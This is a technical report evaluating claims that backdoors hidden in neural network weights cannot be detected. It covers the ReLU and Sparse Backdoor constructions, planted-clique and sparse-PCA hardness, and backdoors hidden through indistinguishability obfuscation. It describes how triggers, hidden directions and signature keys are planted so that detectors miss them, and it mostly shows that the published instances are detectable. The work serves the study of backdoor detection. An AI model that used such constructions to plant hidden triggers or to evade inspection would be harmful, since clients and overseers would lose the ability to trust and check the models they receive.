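According to the lemma that Goldwasser and colleagues use, the two kinds of weights are computationally indistinguishable when m is proportional to d, α is at most ½ and θ is bounded by a constant. This range includes cases that the three tests expose, such as the first backdoor in the table, which has α = ¼ and θ = 1. A single network does not refute a statement about growing d, but the asymptotic behavior of the same tests does.

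With m = d and a fixed θ, the hidden coordinates lie θ√d/(√2·k) standard deviations from the clean mean. If k = d^α with α below ½, this distance grows as a power of d, while the largest deviation among clean coordinates grows only like √(2 ln d). The coordinate test therefore succeeds for every such α once d is large enough, but the required d depends strongly on α. For θ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, the hidden coordinates exceed the largest clean deviation only when d reaches about 30 trillion, so this test would find nothing at any realistic size. With m = d and θ = 0.5, a test using the sum of squared weights has an advantage of 0.14 at every d and every α, including α = ½.

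The backdoor can still be hidden if θ shrinks as d grows. Choudhary and colleagues, who cite the same paper by Brennan and Bresler, state the assumption with a limit of this kind. For t samples, they require

θ = o(k·√(log d / t)),

which means that θ must become vanishingly small compared with the right-hand side. With t = d and α below ½, the right-hand side itself tends to zero, so a constant θ is not allowed. For the ReLU backdoor, the formal claim would then need a trigger that grows with d, since it asks for λ > 1/θ.

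Even this version allows slightly too large a θ at α = ½. The limit there is √(d·log d / t), which is √(log d) times the value at which the eigenvalue test begins to work. A trainer could satisfy the condition with θ = √(d/t)·(log d)^¼, yet the sum of squared weights would shift by (log d)^¼/√2 standard deviations, which grows without bound as d increases. In the example with d = t = 10,000 and k = 100, the limit is about 3.0, but the eigenvalue test already detects θ = 2. The flaw disappears if α stays below ½ or if the trainer drops the logarithm from the limit. Choudhary and colleagues set k to about √d in their experiments, which corresponds to α = ½.

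### Why the advantage cannot be negligible

At any useful strength, this backdoor can be detected with non-negligible advantage. When the shift is small, a test based on the sum of squared weights has an advantage of about 0.4·θ√(m/2d). If θ is one over a polynomial in d, so is the advantage, which is therefore not negligible. Reducing the advantage below 2⁻⁴⁰ with m = d would require θ to be about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the key would then have no more effect than a random vector of the same length.

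Choudhary and colleagues assume only that the advantage for sparse PCA tends to zero, so their theorem guarantees no more than that. They use this weak form because the planted clique conjecture is also stated only in that form, and because subexponential-time algorithms for sparse PCA are already known. They add that nobody can write the advantage as an explicit function of d without a similar explicit rate for planted clique. A client therefore cannot work out from the theorem how large a network must be before the advantage drops below, say, 0.01.

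A small advantage also grows when a client can test many models together. A client with 100 independently produced networks, either all clean or all backdoored with θ = 0.5 and m = d, could raise the advantage from 0.14 to 0.92 by adding up the 100 sums.

### The Sparse Backdoor in pre-trained classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues applied the idea to image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Their attack, called Sparse Backdoor, leaves the part of the network that turns an image into a feature vector unchanged and modifies only the fully connected layers after it. It has three steps:

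1. The attacker picks a secret direction s among the features and optimises a small change to the image, at most 24 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, that pushes the features along s.
2. In each fully connected layer, the attacker chooses some columns of the weight matrix. To each column w they add Gaussian noise η with variance τ² per entry and a multiple ξ of s, where ξ is Gaussian with variance σ². The columns with the largest positive ξ define the secret direction for the next layer.
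3. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the column of the class that triggered images should receive.

Subtracting the original weights and dividing by τ turns each modified column into one sample. The samples come from N(0, I) if the attacker added only noise, and from N(0, I + θssᵀ), with θ = σ²/τ², if the attacker also added the backdoor. The hidden direction is the same as in the ReLU network, but there are far fewer samples.

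On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the architecture. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, it succeeded on 61% to 75%. The hardness assumption applies to these models only if θ is below the limit. Choudhary and colleagues report θ/k for each architecture, and multiplying by k gives θ. The next table compares θ with the limit, k·√(log d / t), using their values of d, k and t. The last column gives the number of standard deviations by which the smallest of these θ values would shift the sum of squares. The limits and the last column are this report's own calculations.

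| Network | d | k | Samples t | Limit | θ used | Shift of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, first fully connected layer | 4,096 | 32 | 39 | 15 | 4,100–16,400 | 280 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 9,200–25,600 | 910 |
| ViT-Small | 384 | 19 | 10 | 15 | 6,400–12,500 | 730 |

Every θ is about 280 to 1,500 times the limit, but the condition requires values far below it. The ConvNet's k is listed as 32, although the stated rule k = ⌊√d⌋ gives 64. Using 64 would change neither the conclusion nor the ratio to the limit. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their values are compatible with the theorem because θ/k does not increase with d across the three networks. However, a ratio that stays in the hundreds does not satisfy a condition that requires it to approach zero, and three network sizes cannot establish a trend.

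A detector with the original weights would therefore find the backdoor with one pass of additions. The proof allows the detector to know these weights, since they are fixed and the hardness should come from the secret direction alone. A client who downloads a model may not have them, but could still check its accuracy. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the noisy but clean ResNet-18 models were right on 94.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over ten runs. The backdoored models were right on 85.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a client who rejected every model below 93% would have an advantage of about 0.9. The theorem covers this detector too, because it is efficient, so a gap this wide is further evidence that the models lie outside the hard range. For the vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, the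 gap was only 0.2 points, and this test would be much weaker.

Lowering θ to the limit would weaken the attack. For ResNet-18, the attacker would have to make the coefficients ξ at least 23 to 38 times smaller, or the noise larger by the same factor. The current noise changes the model's outputs by about 0.25 at the 99th percentile, while the winning class leads by 6.6 to 8.1 on average. Noise 23 to 38 times larger would raise that change to roughly 6 to 10, enough to alter many answers. Nobody has reported how well the trigger works at a θ that the assumption covers.

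The experiments also choose directions and coefficients differently from the proof. The proof treats s as a random sparse direction. In the experiments, s comes from the trigger optimisation and is sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates, so its secrecy depends partly on the optimisation ending somewhere different each time. In the last layer, the attacker gives the most negative coefficients to the classes whose original weights respond most to s. This makes the coefficients depend on the weights, and a detector might notice that dependence without knowing s, although Choudhary and colleagues argue that the step merely permutes independent coefficients. In networks with several modified layers, each secret direction also depends on the coefficients of the layer before. Choudhary and colleagues answer that no efficient algorithm can recover the direction, but a detector only needs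 to notice a difference, and the proof does not rule that out.

### What the three detectors showed

The reported mean advantage of 0.12 comes from Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, three tools that try to reconstruct a trigger and flag a model if they find a suspicious one. Choudhary and colleagues ran each tool on ten backdoored models and ten noisy clean ones for each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset. They averaged the absolute differences between the rates at which a tool flagged backdoored and clean models. With only ten models of each kind, even a detector that guesses at random would get a positive average. If it flagged each model with 30% probability, it would score about 0.16.

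Adding up the counts over all nine combinations gives a clearer picture:

| Tool | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Noisy clean models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than chance. UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the 180 models were independent. None of the three compares the weights with a reference, so their failures are weak evidence about how the sum-of-squares test, or any other test aimed at the hidden variance, would perform.

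### Is a noisy copy a clean model?

The clean models in Choudhary and colleagues' theorem are noisy copies of the original. They count as clean because they are supposed to give the same answer as the original on every input. In the paper's measurements, the copies agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, so they come close to this condition but do not meet it exactly. Agreement was lowest for the ConvNet on CIFAR-10. The copies' accuracy stayed within 0.24 points of the original's in every configuration, and triggers that worked on the backdoored models had almost the same effect on the copies as on the originals, so there is no sign that the noise itself creates a backdoor.

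The more serious objection, which Eggen and colleagues raise in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, is that the noise itself looks suspicious because the noisy reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. The theorem guarantees only that a detector cannot tell noise with a backdoor from noise without one, which does not rule out detecting the noise.

Under Choudhary and colleagues' definition, a detector that rejected every noisy model would be unsound, but its mistakes would matter little if honest publishers almost never released models with this kind of noise. A model repository could then reject all such models and lose almost no honest ones. The argument would be much stronger if honest publishers routinely added noise as the last step before releasing a model, just as the obfuscation result needs honest trainers to obfuscate.

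### A backdoor along a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise by using a direction the network has learned. They insert an extra linear layer before the output and train the whole network. They then train a simple classifier to separate the layer's activations for two classes, such as ships and trucks, and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary. They keep only the largest entries of this vector to get the sparse key v. They multiply the trained weights by a matrix that would add variance θ along v if the weights were independent Gaussians. Finally, they merge the extra layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has its original shape.

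In 16 experiments with ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, an optimised change to the image sent 85% to 100% of source-class images to the target class. The same change misled the unmodified network on 0% to 96% of images, so part of this effect needs no backdoor. For automobiles turned into trucks on the vision transformer, the rates were 91% without the backdoor and 95% with it. Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors.

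The undetectability of this backdoor rests on a separate conjecture. Sparse PCA is hard because the detector doesn't know v. In the Gaussian example with k = 100 and θ = 0.5, a detector that knew v would measure a variance of 1.5 instead of 1 along it, a difference of 35 standard deviations. But in this construction v is not random, and Eggen and colleagues assume that a strong detector knows θ and can estimate v. They conjecture that the detector still fails because nobody knows how the weights of an honestly trained network are distributed, and therefore what variance along v would be normal. The conjecture also requires that the client cannot train clean networks for comparison.

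The size of θ gives some reason for doubt. Eggen and colleagues use θ = 0.1 throughout and add it to the variance of the trained weights, so the ratio of θ to that variance matters. If the extra layer has 512 inputs, started with the common default variance of 1/(3 × 512), or about 0.00065, and changed little during five epochs of training, θ would be about 150 times the variance. For a square matrix of purely Gaussian weights, the eigenvalue test succeeds once the ratio exceeds 1.

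Two features of the setting favour the attacker. Trained weight matrices already contain a few directions with unusually large variance, so a large eigenvalue may come from ordinary learning. The client also never sees the modified layer, only its product with the output layer. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that product has 10 rows instead of 512. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no well-defined range for θ, d or m in which the conjecture should hold. They expect a proof to require a mathematical description of the weights of trained networks, which does not yet exist.

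## How well established is the planted clique conjecture?

The undetectability of both the ReLU backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues and the Sparse Backdoor of Choudhary and colleagues relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, and the argument that sparse PCA is hard starts from planted clique. In the planted clique problem, a fair coin toss decides whether an edge connects each pair of n nodes. Someone may then pick k nodes at random and add every missing edge between them, making them a clique. A detector receives the graph and has to decide whether this happened.

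The largest clique in a random graph on n nodes has about 2 log₂ n nodes. A hidden clique larger than this is detectable in principle, because chance almost never produces one. But the known efficient algorithms need a clique of about √n nodes. In a graph with one million nodes, these two thresholds are about 40 and 1,000 nodes. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm detects a clique of n^(1/2−ε) nodes, for any fixed ε > 0.

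### What efficient algorithms can find

The simplest algorithm looks for nodes with unusually many neighbours. In a random graph with 10,000 nodes, a node has about 5,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 50, and belonging to a clique of k nodes adds about k/2. With k = 500, clique members are about 5 standard deviations above the average, while other nodes are rarely more than 4 above it. Kučera showed in 1995 that this method works once the clique has about √(n log n) nodes, where n is the number of nodes in the graph.

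In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used eigenvectors to find planted cliques whose size is a constant multiple of √n. If we write the graph as a table with +1 for an edge and −1 for a missing one, the eigenvalues of a random graph with no planted clique reach about 2√n, or 200 when n = 10,000. A planted clique pushes an eigenvalue above that level once its size k exceeds √n, or 100. The eigenvalue test on a network's weights has a threshold for the same reason.

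Alon and colleagues also showed how to find smaller cliques by using more computing time. Their algorithm guesses a few members of the clique and keeps only the nodes connected to all of them. Each correct guess removes about half of the ordinary nodes and none of the members, so the clique makes up a larger share of what remains. For a fixed number of guessed members, the number of possible guesses is polynomial in n.

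*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) shows how the running time depends on the size of the clique. Its algorithms count small patterns in the graph, giving missing edges a negative sign, and save time with fast matrix multiplication. The earlier results in the table combine the guessing trick with a message-passing algorithm by Deshpande and Montanari.

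| Clique size | Running time before | Running time now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61√n | n^2.00 | n^2.00 |
| 0.33√n | n^3.00 | n^2.37 |
| 0.21√n | n^3.50 | n^2.79 |
| 0.11√n | n^4.50 | n^3.72 |

For a small multiple λ of √n, the exponent of the running time is about log₂(1/λ) + 1, so the running time is polynomial for every fixed λ. The conjecture instead sets λ = n^(−ε), for which the formula suggests a running time of about n^(ε log₂ n), which is not polynomial. The new algorithms therefore lower the clique size that can be found in polynomial time by a constant factor, which does not contradict the conjecture. They are also far from practical, because the proof limits the patterns to log n/(5 log log n) nodes, which stays below 3 until n exceeds 10²⁶.

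### How long an exhaustive search takes

A search that extends cliques one node at a time has to pass through small cliques before it reaches a large one. A set of s nodes is a clique if all s(s−1)/2 of its pairs are edges, so a random graph has on average C(n, s)·2^(−s(s−1)/2) cliques of size s. This number first rises with s and then falls.

| Nodes n | 2 log₂ n | Largest natural clique, from the count | √n | Most common clique size | Cliques of that size |
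|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18 | 13 | 23 | 7 | 2³⁰ |
| 10,000 | 27 | 21 | 100 | 10 | 2⁶⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 33 | 1,000 | 16 | 2¹⁵⁵ |

The most common clique size grows like log n, so the search takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). At a billion cliques a second, it takes a few seconds for 512 nodes, about 2,500 years for 10,000 nodes, and 10³⁰ years for a million.

The conjecture means very little at n = 512, the number of features in the ResNet-18 classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues modified, because a laptop can search the whole graph. By the usual formulas, the hard window is only k = 18 to 22. Counting the expected cliques exactly would lower the start to about 15, since a random graph of this size has on average 0.3 cliques of 14 nodes and 0.0007 of 15.

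Guessing some of the clique's members also makes the larger graphs easier than the table suggests. Suppose a graph with 10,000 nodes hides a clique of 30. Any six members have the other 24 as common neighbours, plus about 156 ordinary nodes. Since 24 is well above √180 ≈ 13, an efficient algorithm should find the 24 members among these 180 nodes. About one in 7 × 10¹⁰ of the graph's six-node cliques lies inside the hidden one. If checking each six-node clique takes ten passes over the 16,000 pairs of common neighbours, the whole attack takes about 10¹⁶ steps, or 2⁵³, which is roughly four months on one processor core at a billion steps a second.

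Theorists who need a precise lower bound on running time assume a stronger conjecture. In *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences* (2020), Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm propose that for some clique size n^δ, with δ below ½, no algorithm finds the planted clique in n^(o(log n)) time. Brute-force search, which takes n^(O(log n)) time, would then be optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent.

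### Lower bounds against families of algorithms

Since nobody can prove that every efficient algorithm fails, researchers have proved it for one family at a time.

Jerrum introduced the problem in 1992 and studied a Markov chain that keeps a current clique, adds or removes nodes at random, and favours larger cliques. He showed that it does not find hidden cliques much smaller than √n in polynomial time. This is the weakest of the bounds because, as Kunisky and Mao note, the natural version of the chain also fails at constant multiples of √n, where other algorithms succeed, though a variant of the chain does work there.

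Feldman and colleagues proved a statistical-query bound like the one for CLWE. Such bounds apply to problems that provide many samples, and planted clique provides a single graph, so they used a related version of the problem in which each sample is one node's list of connections.

Barak and colleagues studied the sum-of-squares method, a sequence of increasingly precise convex optimisation problems. They proved that level d of the sequence, which takes n^(O(d)) time, misses cliques of up to n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)) nodes, for some constant c. The exponent approaches ½ slowly as n grows. If c were 1, then for level 4 on a graph of one million nodes, the theorem would cover only cliques of up to 2 nodes, which is no restriction.

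The fourth family consists of low-degree polynomials in the edges. The number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. A polynomial's score for detecting the clique is the difference between its averages on planted and random graphs, divided by its standard deviation on random graphs. For n = 10,000 and k = 30, the clique adds about 218 edges to a total with a standard deviation of about 3,535, so the edge count scores 0.06. When k is n^(1/2−ε), even the best polynomial of degree about log n scores close to zero.

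These bounds cover a large share of the methods that people use on such problems, including most spectral methods. But the four bounds are not fully independent. Low-degree polynomials grew out of the proof technique for the sum-of-squares bound, and under suitable conditions they are nearly equivalent to statistical queries.

### Algorithms that beat such bounds elsewhere

Bounds of this kind have wrongly suggested hardness for other problems, as LLL showed for CLWE without noise. Similarly, Gaussian elimination can tell a solvable system of random linear equations modulo 2 from an unsolvable one, although polynomials of degree proportional to n cannot. Like LLL, it combines individual data points exactly. A lower bound against the four families therefore does not rule out an undiscovered algebraic attack.

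The usual reply was that algebraic attacks are fragile, since changing a small fraction of the equations stops Gaussian elimination. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins generalized this idea. He conjectured that if low-degree polynomials fail and the planted structure doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, then no efficient algorithm can succeed once a fixed fraction of the edges is redrawn at random. Planted clique meets the numbering condition, so the conjecture would have extended the low-degree bound to all efficient algorithms, at least for the noisy version of the problem.

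Three papers have since given counterexamples to the conjecture. Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, found one that relied on how Hopkins had defined the noise, and suggested a repair. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, constructed a problem that an algorithm solves in n^(O(log n)) time despite the noise, but on which even polynomials of very high degree fail. This left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could solve such a problem. In July 2026 Mao, in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, showed that one can, with a construction developed in part through conversations with OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

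Mao's planted graphs look perfectly random to any test that examines few edges at a time. Each node receives a hidden list of bits, and an algebraic formula decides from two lists whether an edge connects their nodes. Any set of up to about (log n)² edges then behaves exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials up to that degree have an advantage of zero. The detector works as follows:

1. It picks a few dozen anchor nodes and about √n other nodes.
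2. For each of the other nodes, it records the connections to the anchors as bits, and adds the products of small groups of those bits.
3. It puts these lists side by side as the columns of a matrix and computes the rank modulo 2.

In a random graph, the columns are almost certainly independent. In a planted graph, the algebraic formula confines them to a space with too few dimensions for them to be independent. If the noise is weak enough, it leaves many columns unchanged, and these are still dependent. The test runs in O(n²) time, which is proportional to the size of the input.

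Planted clique has no known algebraic structure of this kind, so the rank test does not apply to it. But the result removes the general principle that let a low-degree bound count as evidence against all algorithms. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such algebraic structure, but nobody has found a natural condition that does so.

Even the original conjecture did not cover planted clique in its standard form. It applied only after random changes to the edges, while a planted clique has every one of its edges. A detector for the noisy problem also solves the exact one, because anyone can add noise to a graph. But a detector for the exact problem need not solve the noisy one, so an algorithm that relies on the clique being complete would not have contradicted the conjecture.

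### Equivalent versions and the missing worst-case reduction

Planted clique lacks the kind of worst-case reduction that supports CLWE. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, and so is approximating its size within a factor of n^(1−ε), but nobody has derived the hardness of planted clique from this. Such a proof is also unlikely to take the usual form. Theorems show that a large class of reductions, those that fix their queries to the solver in advance, cannot base the average-case hardness of an NP problem on an NP-hard one unless complexity classes that most theorists consider distinct are equal.

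The closest result is in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024), which proves that the planted clique conjecture is equivalent to a worst-case statement about graphs that are nearly incompressible, meaning that no short program can print them. A random graph on 10,000 nodes takes about 49,995,000 bits to describe. Planting a clique of 30 nodes saves the 435 bits for its edges, but recording its location takes about 291 bits, so the description shrinks by only 144 bits. If the conjecture holds, every efficient algorithm fails to find the clique in at least one graph that is about this hard to compress. Nobody knows whether this worst-case problem is NP-hard. Hirahara and Shimizu describe the planted clique conjecture as stronger, and less widely believed, than the claim that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms.

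*Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* shows that most versions of the conjecture are either all true or all false. Finding the clique is as hard as detecting it, and an algorithm that finds it with a probability of only 1 over a polynomial could be turned into one that almost never fails. Shimizu's note on the paper explains a simple trick used in part of the proof. Adding many new nodes with random edges to a graph with a hidden clique, then shuffling all the nodes, produces a larger planted clique instance. Repeating this with fresh randomness gives an unreliable solver many chances. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, a graph about 40 times larger is enough to find the clique with probability two thirds. Because the clique then occupies a smaller share of the graph, the equivalence holds for the conjecture across all ε and not for one particular clique size.

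Counting edges gives a detector an advantage of order k²/n, so nobody can assume that every efficient detector's advantage is negligible. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that a published conjecture with a limit of 1/n was false for this reason, which invalidated the results built on it. Nagda and Raghavendra (2025), in *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique*, proved that, under the conjecture, no efficient test does noticeably better than counting edges in large graphs. The limit on the advantage is k²/(2√π·n), where 1 means certainty. For n = 10,000 and k = 30, the limit is 0.025, and a detector with that advantage needs about 1,600 graphs, either all planted or all clean, to become nearly certain which kind they are.

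This theorem gives the explicit rate for planted clique that Choudhary and colleagues lacked, but only when the clique's size varies slightly at random, and the reduction to sparse PCA may weaken the rate. Nagda and Raghavendra also construct other ways of planting a clique that reduce the advantage below n^(−D), for any constant D. A backdoor with a much smaller advantage could perhaps be built from one of these, but the ReLU backdoor and the Sparse Backdoor are not.

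### How cryptographers regard the conjecture

If planted clique is hard, one-way functions exist. One such function takes a random graph and a set of k nodes and returns the graph with those nodes joined into a clique. It is easy to compute, but inverting it means finding a clique. The signature backdoor therefore requires no stronger assumption than the ReLU backdoor does.

Public-key encryption is harder to obtain. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, November 2026) gives the first scheme that makes essential use of the standard conjecture. The scheme still needs a second assumption about noisy linear equations, and it requires planted clique to resist algorithms running in slightly more than polynomial time. The paper's literature survey found no polynomial-time algorithm that detects cliques much smaller than √n. The paper also describes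 a 2016 encryption scheme that hid a clique in a modified random graph. A polynomial-time attack broke that scheme in 2024. Small changes to the graph's distribution can therefore remove the hardness, which is a reason to check how closely a reduction reproduces its target distribution.

Quantum computers have not helped so far, but there is less evidence that the problem is hard for them than for classical computers. *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) notes that the classical lower bounds do not automatically apply to quantum algorithms, so hardness for quantum computers is a separate conjecture. The paper studies measurements that exploit the symmetry of the problem. The most direct one depends only on the number of edges, so it is useless for small cliques. Others retain enough information to detect the clique, but nobody knows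 how to extract it efficiently.

### From planted clique to sparse PCA

In 2013, Berthet and Rigollet gave the first reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA. A simplified version splits the nodes of a 20,000-node graph into two halves, using one half to label the rows of a table and the other to label the columns. Each entry is +1 if an edge connects its row's node to its column's node, and −1 if not. Then a coin flip for each row decides whether to reverse all the signs in that row.

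Without a planted clique, all 100 million entries are independent coin flips. A clique of 100 nodes includes about 50 rows and 50 columns, and in each of those rows the 50 clique entries are all equal. The variance along the direction that weights the 50 clique columns equally is then 1 + 49 × 50/10,000, or about 1.25, compared with 1 without a clique. The table therefore looks like a sparse PCA problem with k = 50 and θ = 0.25, and an efficient sparse PCA detector that worked on such data would detect the clique.

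This reduction has two gaps. First, its samples are not Gaussian, because a few rows contain all of the signal. It therefore rules out only detectors that work for a wider class of distributions, and a detector that works only on Gaussian weights could still exist. Second, with m rows, the reduction produces θ ≈ k²/m, while the best efficient tests need θ of about k/√m, ignoring logarithms. The reduction does not show whether detection is hard between these two values. With m = 10,000, they differ by a factor of 2 for k = 50 (0.25 and 0.5) and by a factor of 10 for k = 10 (0.01 and 0.1).

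The 2019 paper by Brennan and Bresler closed both gaps. Its reduction produces Gaussian samples with extra variance along a sparse direction, as in the backdoored weights. At every sparsity, it shows that detecting the extra variance is hard until it is strong enough for known efficient tests to work, up to logarithmic factors. A substantially better efficient detector for sparse PCA would therefore refute the planted clique conjecture.

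They also showed that a weaker conjecture is enough when the hidden direction is very sparse. If someone found an efficient algorithm for cliques of n^0.45 nodes, but cliques up to n^0.4 remained hard, sparse PCA with t samples would still be hard, up to the same strength, for k well below t^(0.4/3). With t = 10,000, however, that bound is about 3 coordinates, far fewer than the k = 100 of the backdoor in the earlier example.

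At the size of real networks, the reduction gives little reason to think the backdoor is hard to detect. The table with k = 50 and θ = 0.25 came from a clique of 0.71√n nodes, which is large enough for the message-passing algorithm to find, at least if its threshold holds at this size. Reducing θ to 0.05 gives k ≈ 22 and a clique of about 45 nodes, which the guessing attack would find in about 2⁵⁵ steps. The backdoor may still be hard to detect, because an algorithm that finds cliques need not find a sparse direction in Gaussian weights.

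A larger network would help, but the graph would need about 300,000 nodes for the plain search alone to take 2¹²⁸ steps. The first layer would then have 150,000 inputs and 150,000 rows, or 22.5 billion weights, and the guessing attack would still be faster than the search.

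## What does indistinguishability obfuscation add, and what does it rest on?

The Fourier and ReLU backdoors are hidden in weights that start out random, so they suit only networks with such weights. Program obfuscation works for any network. The trainer rewrites the finished model so that it gives the same answers but nobody can read how it computes them. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first appeared in 2001) describes an obfuscator as an efficient compiler whose output does the same thing as the original program but is "unintelligible" in some sense. How much a trainer can hide depends on the definition of "unintelligible".

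### A perfect black box is impossible

The strongest definition of obfuscation, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anything an efficient reader can learn from the obfuscated code could also be learned by running the program. This would be enough for the dishonest trainer, because testers who can only run the model already cannot detect the signature backdoor, and reading the obfuscated code would give them no advantage.

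Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can make every program's code reveal only what queries to the program reveal. Let α and β be random 128-bit strings. Program A returns β on input α and 0 on every other input. Program B takes another program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both can run B on A and get 1. Obfuscation does not prevent this, because an obfuscated A must still return β on α. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess α, and so can't tell A from a program that always returns 0. A and B can be joined into one program with an extra input that selects which one to run, and the code of that program reveals something that queries do not, even after obfuscation.

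The impossibility result extends to threshold circuits of constant depth, which are neural networks with threshold units and a fixed number of layers. But it concerns specially built programs, so it does not show that any particular loan classifier is impossible to obfuscate.

### What iO guarantees

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker notion that Barak and colleagues proposed in the same work. An iO compiler must preserve a circuit's output on every input and make the obfuscated versions of any two equivalent circuits of equal size indistinguishable. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants*, give the example of two programs that compute x² − y². One squares both numbers and subtracts, and the other multiplies x + y by x − y. After obfuscation, nobody should be able to tell which method the program uses.

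Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that a program obfuscated with iO reveals no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. iO therefore does not hide a secret that every such program reveals.

iO alone does not require any computational problem to be hard. A very slow compiler can try all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and output the first that computes the right function, so it compiles equivalent circuits of the same size to the same circuit. If P equaled NP, this compiler could be made efficient, but one-way functions would not exist. This is why Kalavasis and colleagues assume one-way functions as well as iO.

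### Why iO seemed too weak

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that obfuscation might make a backdoor harder to remove, but doubted that iO could also make it white-box undetectable. They did not explain their doubt, but the definition of iO suggests a reason. A backdoored classifier and the clean original disagree on triggered inputs, so they compute different functions, and iO guarantees nothing about circuits that compute different functions. This holds even though triggered inputs are extremely rare, because one input on which the circuits differ is enough to lose the guarantee.

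Goldwasser and colleagues also objected that an obfuscated program does not look like anything a natural training algorithm produces. They were responding to a 2021 paper by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which used obfuscation to build a model that fits its training data and mislabels nearly everything else, yet is indistinguishable from a model that generalises well.

Kalavasis and colleagues used a pseudorandom generator to overcome the difficulty with unequal functions, and changed what counts as an honest model to avoid the objection about naturalness.

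### From network to circuit and back

The construction starts from any trained network f whose inputs and output are numbers between 0 and 1. It has four steps, and an honest trainer skips the second.

1. The trainer converts f into a Boolean circuit C that reads only the first k binary digits of each input value. If the output of f changes by at most L times the change in its input, C is off by at most L/2ᵏ. For L = 100 and k = 20, that is about 0.0001.
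2. The dishonest trainer adds the backdoor to the circuit.
3. The trainer obfuscates the circuit with iO.
4. The trainer converts the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU units.

The last step is difficult because a ReLU network is continuous and reading off a binary digit is not. Just below ½ the first digit is 0, and at ½ it jumps to 1. The network therefore runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of the input, where n is the number of input values, and outputs the median. Each input value can land too close to a jump in at most one copy, so most copies are read correctly. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the network would need 301,057 copies of the obfuscated circuit.

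The backdoor from step 2 divides the digits of the input into three parts. The leading digits x of all the values together form the message, and low-order digits hold a seed s and a signature σ. The trainer draws a secret 128-bit seed s\*, computes r = G(s\*) with a pseudorandom generator G that stretches 128 bits to 256, and creates a signature key pair. The backdoored circuit contains r and the public key vk, but neither s\* nor the signing key:

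C̃(x, s, σ) = the output the trainer wants, if G(s) = r and Verify(vk, x, σ) accepts, and C's usual output otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the key holder writes s\* and a signature on x into the low-order bits of the input. If the message occupies the first 8 bits of each value, no value changes by more than 1/256. A bank that rounded its inputs to 8 bits would erase the trigger.

The key works, but the published proof of this has a gap. The proof applies a bound that holds only when nearby inputs give nearby outputs. The backdoored circuit violates this condition, because changing one digit of the seed can switch the answer from approval to refusal. The key still works because Activate produces values with exactly k digits, and all but one of the 2n + 1 copies read every digit of these values correctly, so the median is the output that the trainer wanted.

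### The proof, hybrid by hybrid

The proof goes from the backdoored model to the clean one through an intermediate model, called a hybrid, that nobody would ever build.

**Backdoored model.** The client receives iO(C̃), with r = G(s\*).

In the hybrid, the client receives the same obfuscated circuit, except that r is a truly random 256-bit string instead of an output of the generator G. If a detector could detect the change, anyone given a string r of unknown origin could build the circuit around it, obfuscate it, and run the detector. This would distinguish G's output from random bits and so break G.

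In the clean model, the client receives iO(C). There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings r, and at most 2¹²⁸ of them are outputs of G, so a random r is an output of G with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Otherwise, no seed s satisfies G(s) = r, and the backdoor in the hybrid can never be triggered. The hybrid circuit then agrees with C on every input, so iO guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.

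A detector's total advantage is therefore at most its advantage against G, plus 2⁻¹²⁸, plus its advantage against iO. Sahai and Waters had used the same trick in 2013 to build public-key encryption from iO and one-way functions. (In one place the appendix of Kalavasis and colleagues has G(r) where the argument needs r.)

The generator is essential because a simpler design fails, as Kalavasis and colleagues explain. In that design, the circuit contains a logical formula, and anyone who can satisfy the formula can use the backdoor. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is NP-hard, but only in the worst case. For any particular formula, some detector has a satisfying assignment built in and can use it to recognise the backdoor. With a generator, the trainer draws a fresh seed for each model, and no single detector can have all the seeds built in.

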